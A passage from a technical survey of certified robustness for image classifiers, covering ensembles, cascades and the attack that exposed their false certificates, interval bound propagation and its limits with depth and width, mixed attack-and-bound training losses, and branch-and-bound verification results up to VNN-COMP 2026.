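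That baseline was weak, since the small MNIST network of Wong and colleagues had certified 95.0% on its own at the same radius, over nine points more than the ten specialists. Jonas and Evans reported results only for MNIST and wrote that their methods could not yet scale beyond tiny models. To certify an average, they treated the ensemble as one larger network, so the verifier still had to handle all of it at once.

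They also considered a system that rejects an image unless every member agrees on its class. An attacker can then cause a misclassification only by pushing every member to the same wrong class, and one member certified on that image is enough to rule this out. With ten specialists, the system certified 85.4% of images against misclassification. This guarantee is weaker because an attacker may still be able to cause a rejection. The system also rejected 9.7% of unperturbed images. A majority vote needs more than half the members to be certified on the same image. When each member was checked separately, five specialists met this requirement for almost no images.

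For ℓ2 perturbations, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out what the members of an averaged ensemble need. Let m be the ensemble's margin over a rival at the unperturbed image, g the length of that margin's gradient, and β a limit on how fast the members' gradients can change. The ensemble keeps its prediction within radius r if

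g ≤ m/r − βr for every rival,

and it cannot do so if g exceeds m/r + βr for some rival. Large margins help, and so do gradients that point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the average. The cancellation is the same as in the linear bounds of Zhang and colleagues, with gradients in place of the coefficients aₜ.

Ordinary networks have such a large β that the condition certifies almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues used randomized smoothing for the certificates. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 1.5, one network reached 21.9% certified accuracy and a plain average of three reached 24.2%. Penalising similar gradients and small margins during training raised this to 30.3%, in an ensemble built from networks already trained for robustness. Most of the improvement came with the change in training. Certification requires running all three networks on each of the many noisy copies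 of an image.

### Cascades

Wong and colleagues proposed cascades in 2018 to use the model capacity that certified training left unused. They trained a first network as usual, a second only on the images that the first could not certify, and so on. At test time, the image passes through the networks in order until a verifier certifies a network's prediction, which the cascade then returns as certified. If no prediction can be certified, the cascade returns the last network's prediction without a certificate.

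The reported gains were far larger than those from averaging. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Wong and colleagues' residual cascade reached a certified accuracy of 63.6%, ten points above the single network. Clean accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1% because later networks received only the images that earlier ones had failed to certify. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 21.8% to 29.1%.

Mangal and colleagues showed that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificate is correct. In a simple example, inputs lie on a line and the radius is 1. Network A predicts "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it, while network B predicts "cat" below 2 and "dog" above it. At the input 0.8, network A predicts "dog", but its boundary is only 0.8 away, so it has no certificate. Network B predicts "cat" with its boundary 1.2 away, so the cascade returns "cat" as certified. If the input moves by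 0.4 to 1.2, which is within the radius, network A's boundary is 1.2 away. Its prediction of "dog" is now certified, and the cascade returns "dog".

Network B does predict "cat" everywhere within 1 of the original input, as certified. The error is to infer that the cascade does too. That inference requires network B to supply the cascade's prediction throughout this neighbourhood, which the verifier never checks. A different network may supply the prediction at a nearby input, because the choice of network depends on which certificates succeed there.

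The rule for uncertified images creates a second gap. A perturbation may leave a network's prediction unchanged but move the input close enough to the network's decision boundary that the certificate fails. If every other certificate fails too, the output is the last network's prediction, which may be different.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits both gaps. It searches for networks that disagree with the cascade's prediction, then uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation at which one of them certifies its prediction and all the earlier networks fail to certify theirs. It also tries to find perturbations at which every network before the last fails to certify. Running the verifier at each step would be slow, so the attack uses the networks' scores instead, increasing the margin of the network it wants to certify and reducing the margins of the others.

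They ran it on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had released. The table gives the results for the small architecture. Its fifth column is the share of supposedly certified and correct predictions that the attack changed.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy, best single network | Reported certified accuracy, cascade | False certificates found | Accuracy under attack, cascade |
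|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 94.9% | 96.1% | 81.9% | 17.5% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 46.4% | 56.7% | 11.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.3% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 46.1% | 49.9% | 3.6% | 49.3% |

The MNIST cascades were far less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations than their own best member. Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades and compared each one's accuracy under attack with the best single network's certified accuracy. The cascade's accuracy was lower in seven cases, all on MNIST, and higher for every CIFAR-10 cascade. These results contradict the paper's statement that it was almost always lower. The CIFAR-10 cascades may therefore be somewhat more robust than one network, but nobody has proved it.

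The reported 63.6% also lacks a valid proof. Mangal and colleagues could not attack that cascade because the released versions of the residual ℓ∞ cascades contained only one network.

### What a sound repair costs

Mangal and colleagues replace the cascade with a weighted vote. Every network votes for its predicted class, and the class with the most votes wins. In the worst case, every network without a certificate switches to the strongest rival, while those with certificates cannot change. The vote is therefore certified if

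certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

The weighted voting rule is sound, but it works well only when the networks certify many of the same images, and the members of a cascade rarely do. With equal votes, the large CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255 certified 18.1% of images, compared with 52.7% for its best member. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, certified accuracy returned to 52.7%, but over 99% of the weight went to the first network, so the vote effectively selected that network.

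Members trained independently on all the data had the opposite problem: they were too similar for a vote to help. Three small networks at 2/255 certified 43.5% of images with equal votes and 42.4% with learned weights, both below the best member's 46.4%. An unsound cascade of the same three would have reported 55.5%. Mangal and colleagues also prove that a cascade is sound if it tries the networks in every order and requires more than half of them to certify the same class, but they present this as another form of equal voting.

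One can also keep the cascade and require a larger radius. Suppose network k is certified to predict class y everywhere within 2ε of an input. For any perturbed input within ε of the original, the surrounding region of radius ε lies inside the certified region, so network k is robust there too, and an exact verifier would confirm it. The cascade could still use the answer of an earlier network that is certified at the perturbed input. But that certificate would also cover the original input, so the earlier network must predict the same class at both. If every earlier network predicts y at the original input, the cascade's answer cannot change.

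*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a similar enlargement, which for norm balls means doubling the radius, to analyse cascades of classifiers that may abstain. It bounds the average error over a data distribution but does not certify individual inputs. In practice, doubling the radius lowers certified accuracy substantially. For the CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, doubling the ℓ2 radius from 36/255 lowers it by over 14 points. A repaired cascade would have to recover that loss before it showed any net gain.

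### Selector networks

No one has proved that the rule a cascade uses to choose between networks is stable. In *Certify or Predict*, Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) certify the choice itself. Their architecture, ACE, combines a large, accurate core network with a smaller certified network and a selection mechanism that determines which of the two classifies each input. The core network can be any existing high-accuracy model because it needs no retraining.

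A certificate for the combined prediction at radius ε then needs two proofs:

1. The selector sends every input within ε of the image to the certified network.
2. The certified network predicts the same class for all of those inputs.

Without the first proof, a perturbation could divert the image to the core network, which is the gap Mangal and colleagues found in cascades. When the selector is a network, it has two possible outputs, so the first proof is an ordinary robustness certificate for a two-class classifier, which interval bounds or linear relaxation can supply. The released code, eth-sri's *ACE*, installs auto_LiRPA, the bound library of Xu and colleagues, and includes instructions for TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

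Images sent to the core network have no guarantee about their class. Even if the selector provably sends all nearby inputs there too, the core network can still misclassify some of them. A certificate would require verifying this large network directly, which the design is meant to avoid. If the selector's decision is not provably stable, an attacker may also be able to choose which network classifies the image.

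The combined system therefore cannot certify an image that its small certified network fails to certify alone. Adding the core network raises clean accuracy, but certified accuracy can at best equal that of the small network, and it falls whenever the selector sends a certifiable image to the core network. Accordingly, Müller and colleagues compare ACE with earlier methods that lost much more clean accuracy for similar certified robustness.

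In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) applied the design to randomized smoothing. Their system, ACES, uses a smoothed selector and a smoothed certified network. On ImageNet, it reached 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1. The difference, 51.8% of images, consists of those that ACES classifies correctly when unperturbed but cannot certify at that radius. The paper reports that users can also adjust the balance between the two accuracies after training.

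The more recent certified accuracies from Mao and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2026) are for single networks. This suggests that combined designs are no longer central to deterministic certification, though they may still be in use.

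## 2021–2024: why depth and width add little under interval bounds

Larger networks are more accurate under ordinary training, and generally under adversarial training too, but interval bound propagation (IBP) has benefited far less from size. Researchers still report most interval-based results, including those from 2026, on CNN7, a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers that Xu and colleagues used in 2020.

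Shi and colleagues compared CNN7 with a WideResNet and a ResNeXt, using the same schedule and batch normalization after every layer. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, average certified accuracy was 34.4% for CNN7, 34.1% for the WideResNet and 33.1% for the ResNeXt, and the WideResNet took twice as long to train as CNN7. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, their best runs reached 17.6%, 17.5% and 14.2%, respectively. Larger networks are difficult partly because intervals widen at every layer, even before training begins.

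### How intervals grow with depth

Under IBP, the width of a unit's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Shi and colleagues calculated the average growth in an untrained network whose random weights are symmetric about zero. If each unit has n inputs and the average absolute weight is E|W|, an affine layer multiplies the average width by n·E|W|. The ReLU after it halves the result, because on average half of each interval's width lies below zero. A layer with its ReLU therefore multiplies the width by

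(n/2)·E|W|.

Standard initialization gives a unit with n inputs weights of about 1/√n in size. The unit then adds n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so activations don't explode from layer to layer. Interval bounds use the weights' absolute values, so nothing cancels and the sum is larger by a factor of about √n. With PyTorch's default initialization, interval width grows by a factor of √n/4 per layer. The table applies this formula to CNN7 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. The output layer's factor is √n/2 because no ReLU follows it.

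| Layer | Inputs per unit (n) | Growth factor | Total growth so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 7.8 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 47 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 397 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 3,400 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 152,000 |
| Output | 512 | 11.3 | 1.7 million |

At radius 8/255, each input interval is 0.063 wide and the average output interval is about 108,000 wide.

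Interval width grows exponentially with the number of layers. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels multiplies the interval width by 6. Seven such layers multiply it by about 280,000, and fifty by about 8 × 10³⁸, which is more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Adding channels has a milder effect, since quadrupling them only doubles each layer's growth factor.

### Holding the growth near 1

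Shi and colleagues choose the initial weights so that the growth factor is 1. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average absolute weight 2/n. For n = 576, the standard deviation is 0.0044, less than a fifth of its value under the PyTorch default. A residual connection adds two intervals of similar width, which roughly doubles the width, so Shi and colleagues halve the weights that follow it.

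The weights change as soon as training starts, and the warm-up penalties then take over from the initialization. In the penalty on widening intervals, let Δ₀ be the average interval width at the input and Δᵢ the average at layer i. With m layers, the penalty is

(1/τm) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ), with τ = 0.5.

The penalty on interval width applies to a layer only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The penalty on unbalanced units applies when active units contribute more than twice, or less than half, as much as inactive ones to a layer's mean or variance. The weight on both penalties falls to zero as the perturbation radius reaches its target.

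The initialization didn't help on its own. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with batch normalization in every layer, average certified accuracy over five runs was 33.0% with neither the initialization nor the penalties, 32.4% with only the initialization, 33.7% with only the penalties and 34.4% with both. One reason is that smaller weights also shrink the ordinary activations. For n = 576, Shi and colleagues' formula implies that a typical activation shrinks by a factor of 13.5 at each layer, so an interval that keeps the same width becomes looser relative to the activations.

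Batch normalization then scales the activations back up, which also widens the intervals. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the total growth through CNN7 was 16.3 with standard initialization and 11.6 with the new one. By the fourth epoch, the values were 11.9 and 11.2, so the new initialization had lost most of its advantage.

Together, the two changes helped most where the intervals grew most. On TinyImageNet, they raised the ResNeXt's certified accuracy by 1.3 points over plain IBP, compared with 0.5 points for CNN7, but the ResNeXt was still more than three points behind CNN7. Exploding intervals make it hard to start training a deep network, but controlling them did not make the more complicated networks better than CNN7.

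### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured looseness in a way that does not depend on the size of the weights. They define propagation tightness as

τ = width of the smallest box containing every reachable output / width of the IBP box.

This τ is unrelated to the threshold in the penalty above. A tightness of 1 means IBP gives the exact box, and a value near 0 means almost all of the IBP box is slack.

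Much of their theory concerns deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without ReLUs. For an input radius ε, the two output radii are

optimal: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, and IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε.

The optimal calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix's entries before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. In the earlier example of a network that computes x − x, the optimal box has zero width and the tightness is 0.

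The two boxes are the same size only if no paths from an input to an output would have cancelled each other. In a two-layer network, an input can affect an output through every hidden unit, and the sign of each path is the sign of the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact if and only if, for each pair of input and output, all the non-zero paths have the same sign. Networks with only non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some networks with weights of both signs.

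This severely restricts what the network can compute. When all the weights are non-zero, one can independently choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined d × d matrix, or 199 of 10,000 for d = 100. Every output must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact reverse. For example, if one class score rises with both of two pixels, another cannot rise with one pixel and fall with the other. Such combinations are useful for classification, so requiring exact intervals reduces accuracy.

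A randomly initialized network is far from meeting the condition. For a two-layer linear network with Gaussian weights and n hidden units, tightness is approximately √(π/2n), because the optimal sum grows like √n and the IBP sum grows like n. At n = 500, close to the width of CNN7's last hidden layer, tightness is 0.056. In a network with L layers, tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. If every hidden layer has 500 units, this limit is about 0.0002 for six layers and 3 × 10⁻¹³ for twenty.

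Tightness therefore falls slowly with width and exponentially with depth. Rescaling a layer's weights changes both boxes by the same factor, so the initialization of Shi and colleagues does not affect tightness.

Computing the optimal box for a ReLU network is intractable, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for an infinitesimal box around each image, within which no ReLU switches on or off. They checked this approximation against exact values for a three-layer network on MNIST. The average error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to the training radius of 0.05 and 2.2% at twice that radius.

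### The accuracy cost of tighter bounds

Training on interval bounds raises tightness. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step that lowers the extra loss caused by the intervals does not reduce tightness. Their proof assumes that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that changing the weights alters the optimal box much less, in relative terms, than it alters the IBP box. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

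The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. PGD is adversarial training without interval bounds. IBP-R uses intervals as a weak penalty alongside attacks, and SABR propagates intervals from only a small part of the permitted region. The accuracies for IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
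| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, 2/255 and 8/255. At 2/255, certified accuracy also falls, so plain IBP makes the bounds tighter than they need to be. A strong verifier can prove robustness for the IBP-R network even though the network's IBP box is about thirty times too wide. At 8/255, the two tightest networks certify the most images. For a smaller network trained over a range of radii, IBP's tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to about 1.3/255 and increased it at radii of about 2.5/255 and above.

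Networks also lost much of their capacity to inactive units. In Shi and colleagues' best CNN7 configuration at 8/255, an average of 76% of ReLUs were inactive. Without batch normalization, 91% were inactive and certified accuracy was 4.3 points lower.

### What happened when researchers changed depth and width

Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using IBP at radius 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images, which they used to measure how well each network could fit the data, rose up to seven layers and then fell. Overfitting cannot explain the decline, because an overfitted network would do well on its training images. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which Mao and colleagues interpret as stronger regularisation. Deeper networks start with much looser bounds, so training has to restrict their weights more. This explanation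 fits the curves, but the experiment covers only one dataset and one radius and does not vary tightness separately from depth.

By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width raised certified accuracy on the training images at every step, by less each time, and gradually reduced tightness. The next table gives certified accuracy on test images, measured with a complete verifier. "Wider" means four times the usual width on MNIST and twice on the other datasets.

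| Dataset and radius | Training | Usual width | Wider | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% | +0.44 |
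| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% | +0.15 |

Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures show a small fall for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The largest gain, 1.16 points, was for IBP-R, which restricts tightness least of the three methods. Several of the other changes could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 points between repeated runs of CNN7 at 8/255, and Mao and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers. Mao and colleagues point out that the gains, though small, are similar to those from several years of work on training methods.

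The returns from added width also diminish. On TinyImageNet, going from half the usual width to the usual width added 0.67 points for SABR, and doubling the width again added 0.15. Width made a large difference only for a network that was too small. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%.

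Mao and colleagues give a further reason why width helps. They analyze a narrow layer that compresses the data, followed by a second layer that restores it. If the data vary in only k independent directions, k hidden units are enough to recover every point exactly, but boxes still widen. For randomly oriented data in a space of very many dimensions, the average IBP radius grows by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the optimal radius grows by a factor roughly proportional to √k. With k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. Recovering a box without loss requires as many hidden units as there are input values, so that the layer can copy them. Interval training can therefore benefit from width that ordinary training on the same data would not need.

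### What interval analysis can express

These experiments don't show whether the limit lies in the networks or in training. In principle, suitable networks exist. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network stays within δ of the function and has interval bounds on every box in the region that are within δ of the function's true range there. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to other activation functions and concludes that one can always construct provably robust networks with them.

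In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a result that seems to contradict this. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. But no ReLU network of any shape allows interval analysis to prove robustness for all three points at all of these radii.

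The small network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, which is positive exactly when x is between −1 and 1, so it classifies all three points correctly. For inputs between −r and r, each ReLU has the interval [0, r]. Only one ReLU can be positive at a time, so the true minimum is 1 − r, but interval analysis subtracts both maximums and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. Interval analysis can therefore certify the middle point only for radii below 0.5.

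Other networks do better, but none can cover every radius below 1. A perfect classifier must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the class changes. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between them also include that output. Here, the bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 include 0, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there. They also state the general result that no network can represent a non-invertible function in a way that makes interval analysis precise everywhere.

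The existence and impossibility theorems are compatible. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, the existence theorem guarantees a network that interval analysis can certify at all three points. The impossibility theorem rules out only a single network that works for every radius up to 1. Image benchmarks test one fixed radius, so the impossibility theorem does not rule out high certified accuracy on them. It also does not establish why certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for that gap.

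Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at fixed radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes. Interval analysis cannot certify any such network at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more of these points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of these points robustly if no interval proof is required. Interval certification can therefore require more than one hidden layer, even though adding layers beyond seven made training results worse.

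Tighter bounds remove some of these limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) studies which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose bounds a given relaxation computes exactly. For some functions, even convex ones of one variable, no such network exists under IBP. Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable, and sometimes for exponentially more networks that represent the same function. But no relaxation that treats each neuron separately is sufficient for the class of convex, monotone functions of several variables, which includes max(x, y). This result concerns exact bounds, so it too is compatible with the approximation theorem, which allows a small error.

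### Why existence does not settle trainability

An existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent still has to find them in a network of practical size. According to Mirman and colleagues, earlier work proved that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard. Mao and colleagues cite a more favourable result, that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

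More expressive bounds can also be harder to train on. Mao and colleagues cite Jovanović and others, who attribute the poor results of tight relaxations to harder optimisation problems. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is an exception. Shi and colleagues report 56.4% certified accuracy for a CNN7 trained on linear bounds throughout without loss fusion, compared with 52.9% for their own IBP method. With loss fusion, the certified accuracy of linear-bound training fell to 39.6%.

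The impossibility proof of Mirman and colleagues does not cover the absolute value as an activation function, and a network that computes 1 − |x| with an absolute-value unit has exact interval bounds. But in their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLUs with such functions made neither training nor certification easier.

ℓ∞-distance networks depart further from the standard design by using units that compute distances in place of weighted sums. According to appliedAI's *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets*, a shallow network of this kind with one unit per training example can reach 100% robust accuracy on data whose classes are sufficiently separated. In practice, the first version certified 35.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 after 800 epochs, about the same as CNN7 trained with IBP. A later change to the loss function, with the same training procedure, raised certified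 accuracy considerably.

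## 2022–2026: losses that mix attacks with bounds, and verification after training

At small radii, interval training makes the bounds tighter than they need to be and loses accuracy as a result. From 2022, several groups therefore stopped requiring the training loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. An attack gives a loss at or below the worst case, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives one at or above it, and the new methods train on a value in between. SABR runs an attack, then propagates intervals from a small box around the perturbed image it finds. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of the network and attacks the second part, and STAPS does the same starting from a small box like SABR's. MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

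L = (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP,

where L_PGD is the attack loss and L_IBP is the interval loss. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives plain IBP.

The best α is often tiny. For MTL-IBP, De Palma uses 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, but only 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.002 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Such a small weight can still matter because the interval loss is very large when the intervals are loose. But a low mixed loss does not guarantee robustness in the worst case, so these networks need a separate verifier after training to certify their predictions.

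### Gains on 64-pixel images

The table gives TinyImageNet results at 1/255 from CTBENCH, which compares certified training methods in one software library. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* quotes every row except CROWN-IBP, which De Palma quotes. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers |
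|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 74% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 78% |
| SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 69% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 30.63% | 22.31% | 73% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 77% |

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 7.9 points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy is 9.2 points higher. The other mixed losses gain much less. SABR certifies fewer images than CROWN-IBP, which trains on true upper bounds.

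This ranking depends heavily on tuning. De Palma lowered the weight on the interval part of several mixed losses and trained four networks with each. SABR averaged 41.1% clean and 26.5% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 41.2% and 26.4%, and IBP-R 41.1% and 26.0%. The differences between the three methods are within the variation between runs, while SABR's certified accuracy is 5.5 points higher than in CTBENCH. The weight on the interval part seems to matter more than how a method combines it with the attack.

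Mixed losses produced the first large improvement on ImageNet64 since 2020. The next table compares results that De Palma reports with the two earlier ones, all at 1/255. Exp-IBP also mixes the attack and interval losses. CC-IBP averages the margins under attack with the interval bounds on those margins, then computes a single loss from the average.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
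|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | WideResNet | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Linear relaxation with loss fusion, 2020 | WideResNet | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| SABR, 2024 evaluation | CNN7 | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Exp-IBP, 2024 | CNN7 | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| CC-IBP, 2026 | CNN7 | 25.9% | 13.7% |

Certified accuracy rose by 5.0 points between 2020 and 2026 and clean accuracy by 9.7 points, even though the later networks had a simpler architecture. The share of correctly classified images that were also certified barely changed, from 54% to 53%, so the later networks certified more images because they classified more of them correctly. Moving from Exp-IBP to CC-IBP added 3.2 points of clean accuracy but only 0.4 points of certified accuracy.

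These gains may have more to do with the small radius than with the larger datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH reports 56.0% certified accuracy for IBP and 64.4% for MTL-IBP, a gain similar to the one on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the figures are 35.3% and 35.4%. Both 64-pixel benchmarks use a radius of 1/255, where mixed losses help most, and neither has comparable results at larger radii.

De Palma also notes that he tuned the settings on the evaluation images, as earlier work had done. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore partly reflect this tuning, but it is unlikely to explain the differences of five to eight points.

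### Branch and bound

A network trained with a small α has much looser intervals than one trained with plain IBP, so most of its certificates require a complete verifier. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a bound on the margin and, if it is too loose to prove robustness, split the problem into two smaller ones and bound each separately.

Verifiers usually divide the problem by choosing an unstable ReLU and considering its on and off states separately. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) from the discussion of interval limits shows why this helps. For x between −0.7 and 0.7, the interval lower bound is −0.4, which is too low to prove that the output is positive. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is always off and the bound becomes 0.3. The bound is also 0.3 if x is at most 0. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the output is always positive.

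A hard image may need many such splits. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations of states, which is over a billion for k = 30. The verifier discards a branch as soon as its bound proves the branch safe, and it can stop if it finds a counterexample. The worst-case running time is still exponential in k, so every evaluation has a time limit.

De Palma first tries quick methods (interval bounds, linear relaxation and an attack) and runs branch and bound only on the images they leave undecided. The time limit is 600 seconds per image, compared with 1,800 in the 2024 paper by De Palma and others that introduced Exp-IBP. He evaluates on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the 10,000 validation images of TinyImageNet and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet64.

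Verifying a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 took less than eight hours on one GPU, while an ImageNet64 network took about 12 days to verify and about four days to train. About three-quarters of the ImageNet64 images are misclassified and need no verification, so the remaining 13,000 or so took an average of about 80 seconds each. Because of the computation required, De Palma tested only two training methods on ImageNet64. He also acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify individual predictions in real time.

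Verification takes more work with more classes, because the verifier must rule out 9 rival classes on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet64. De Palma's verifier handles them together by attaching a small ReLU network that computes the smallest margin. This network grows with the number of classes, and its ReLUs may also need splitting. On the two larger datasets, he therefore leaves out every rival that the quick bounds have already excluded.

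### How often verification fails on wider networks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made from networks of this kind. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them with MTL-IBP, using CNN7 and a wider version of it. He ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the unsettled images to the certified ones, which gives an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

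| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
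| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network has higher clean accuracy than the standard CNN7, but its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower and it leaves more than twice as many images unsettled. It may be more or less robust than the standard network, since their possible ranges of robust accuracy overlap almost entirely. Verification therefore limits what researchers can learn about the benefit of width. On TinyImageNet, the wider network leaves 70% more images unsettled, but its certified accuracy is still half a point higher. Width makes no difference to the share of unsettled images at 8/255, where a larger α keeps the intervals tighter.

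Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 images reached the 1,000-second time limit. These failed attempts alone would take 35 days if run one after another, with almost half of that time spent on the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

### What the 2026 verifiers solved

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten test images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. Two had taken under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, and three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, while the other three had reached the time limit. This left 18 of the 60 instances unsolved at the start. The competition allowed six hours for the whole benchmark, an average of six minutes per instance, and each team chose from a list of similarly priced cloud machines.

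| Verifier | Robustness proved | Counterexample found | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
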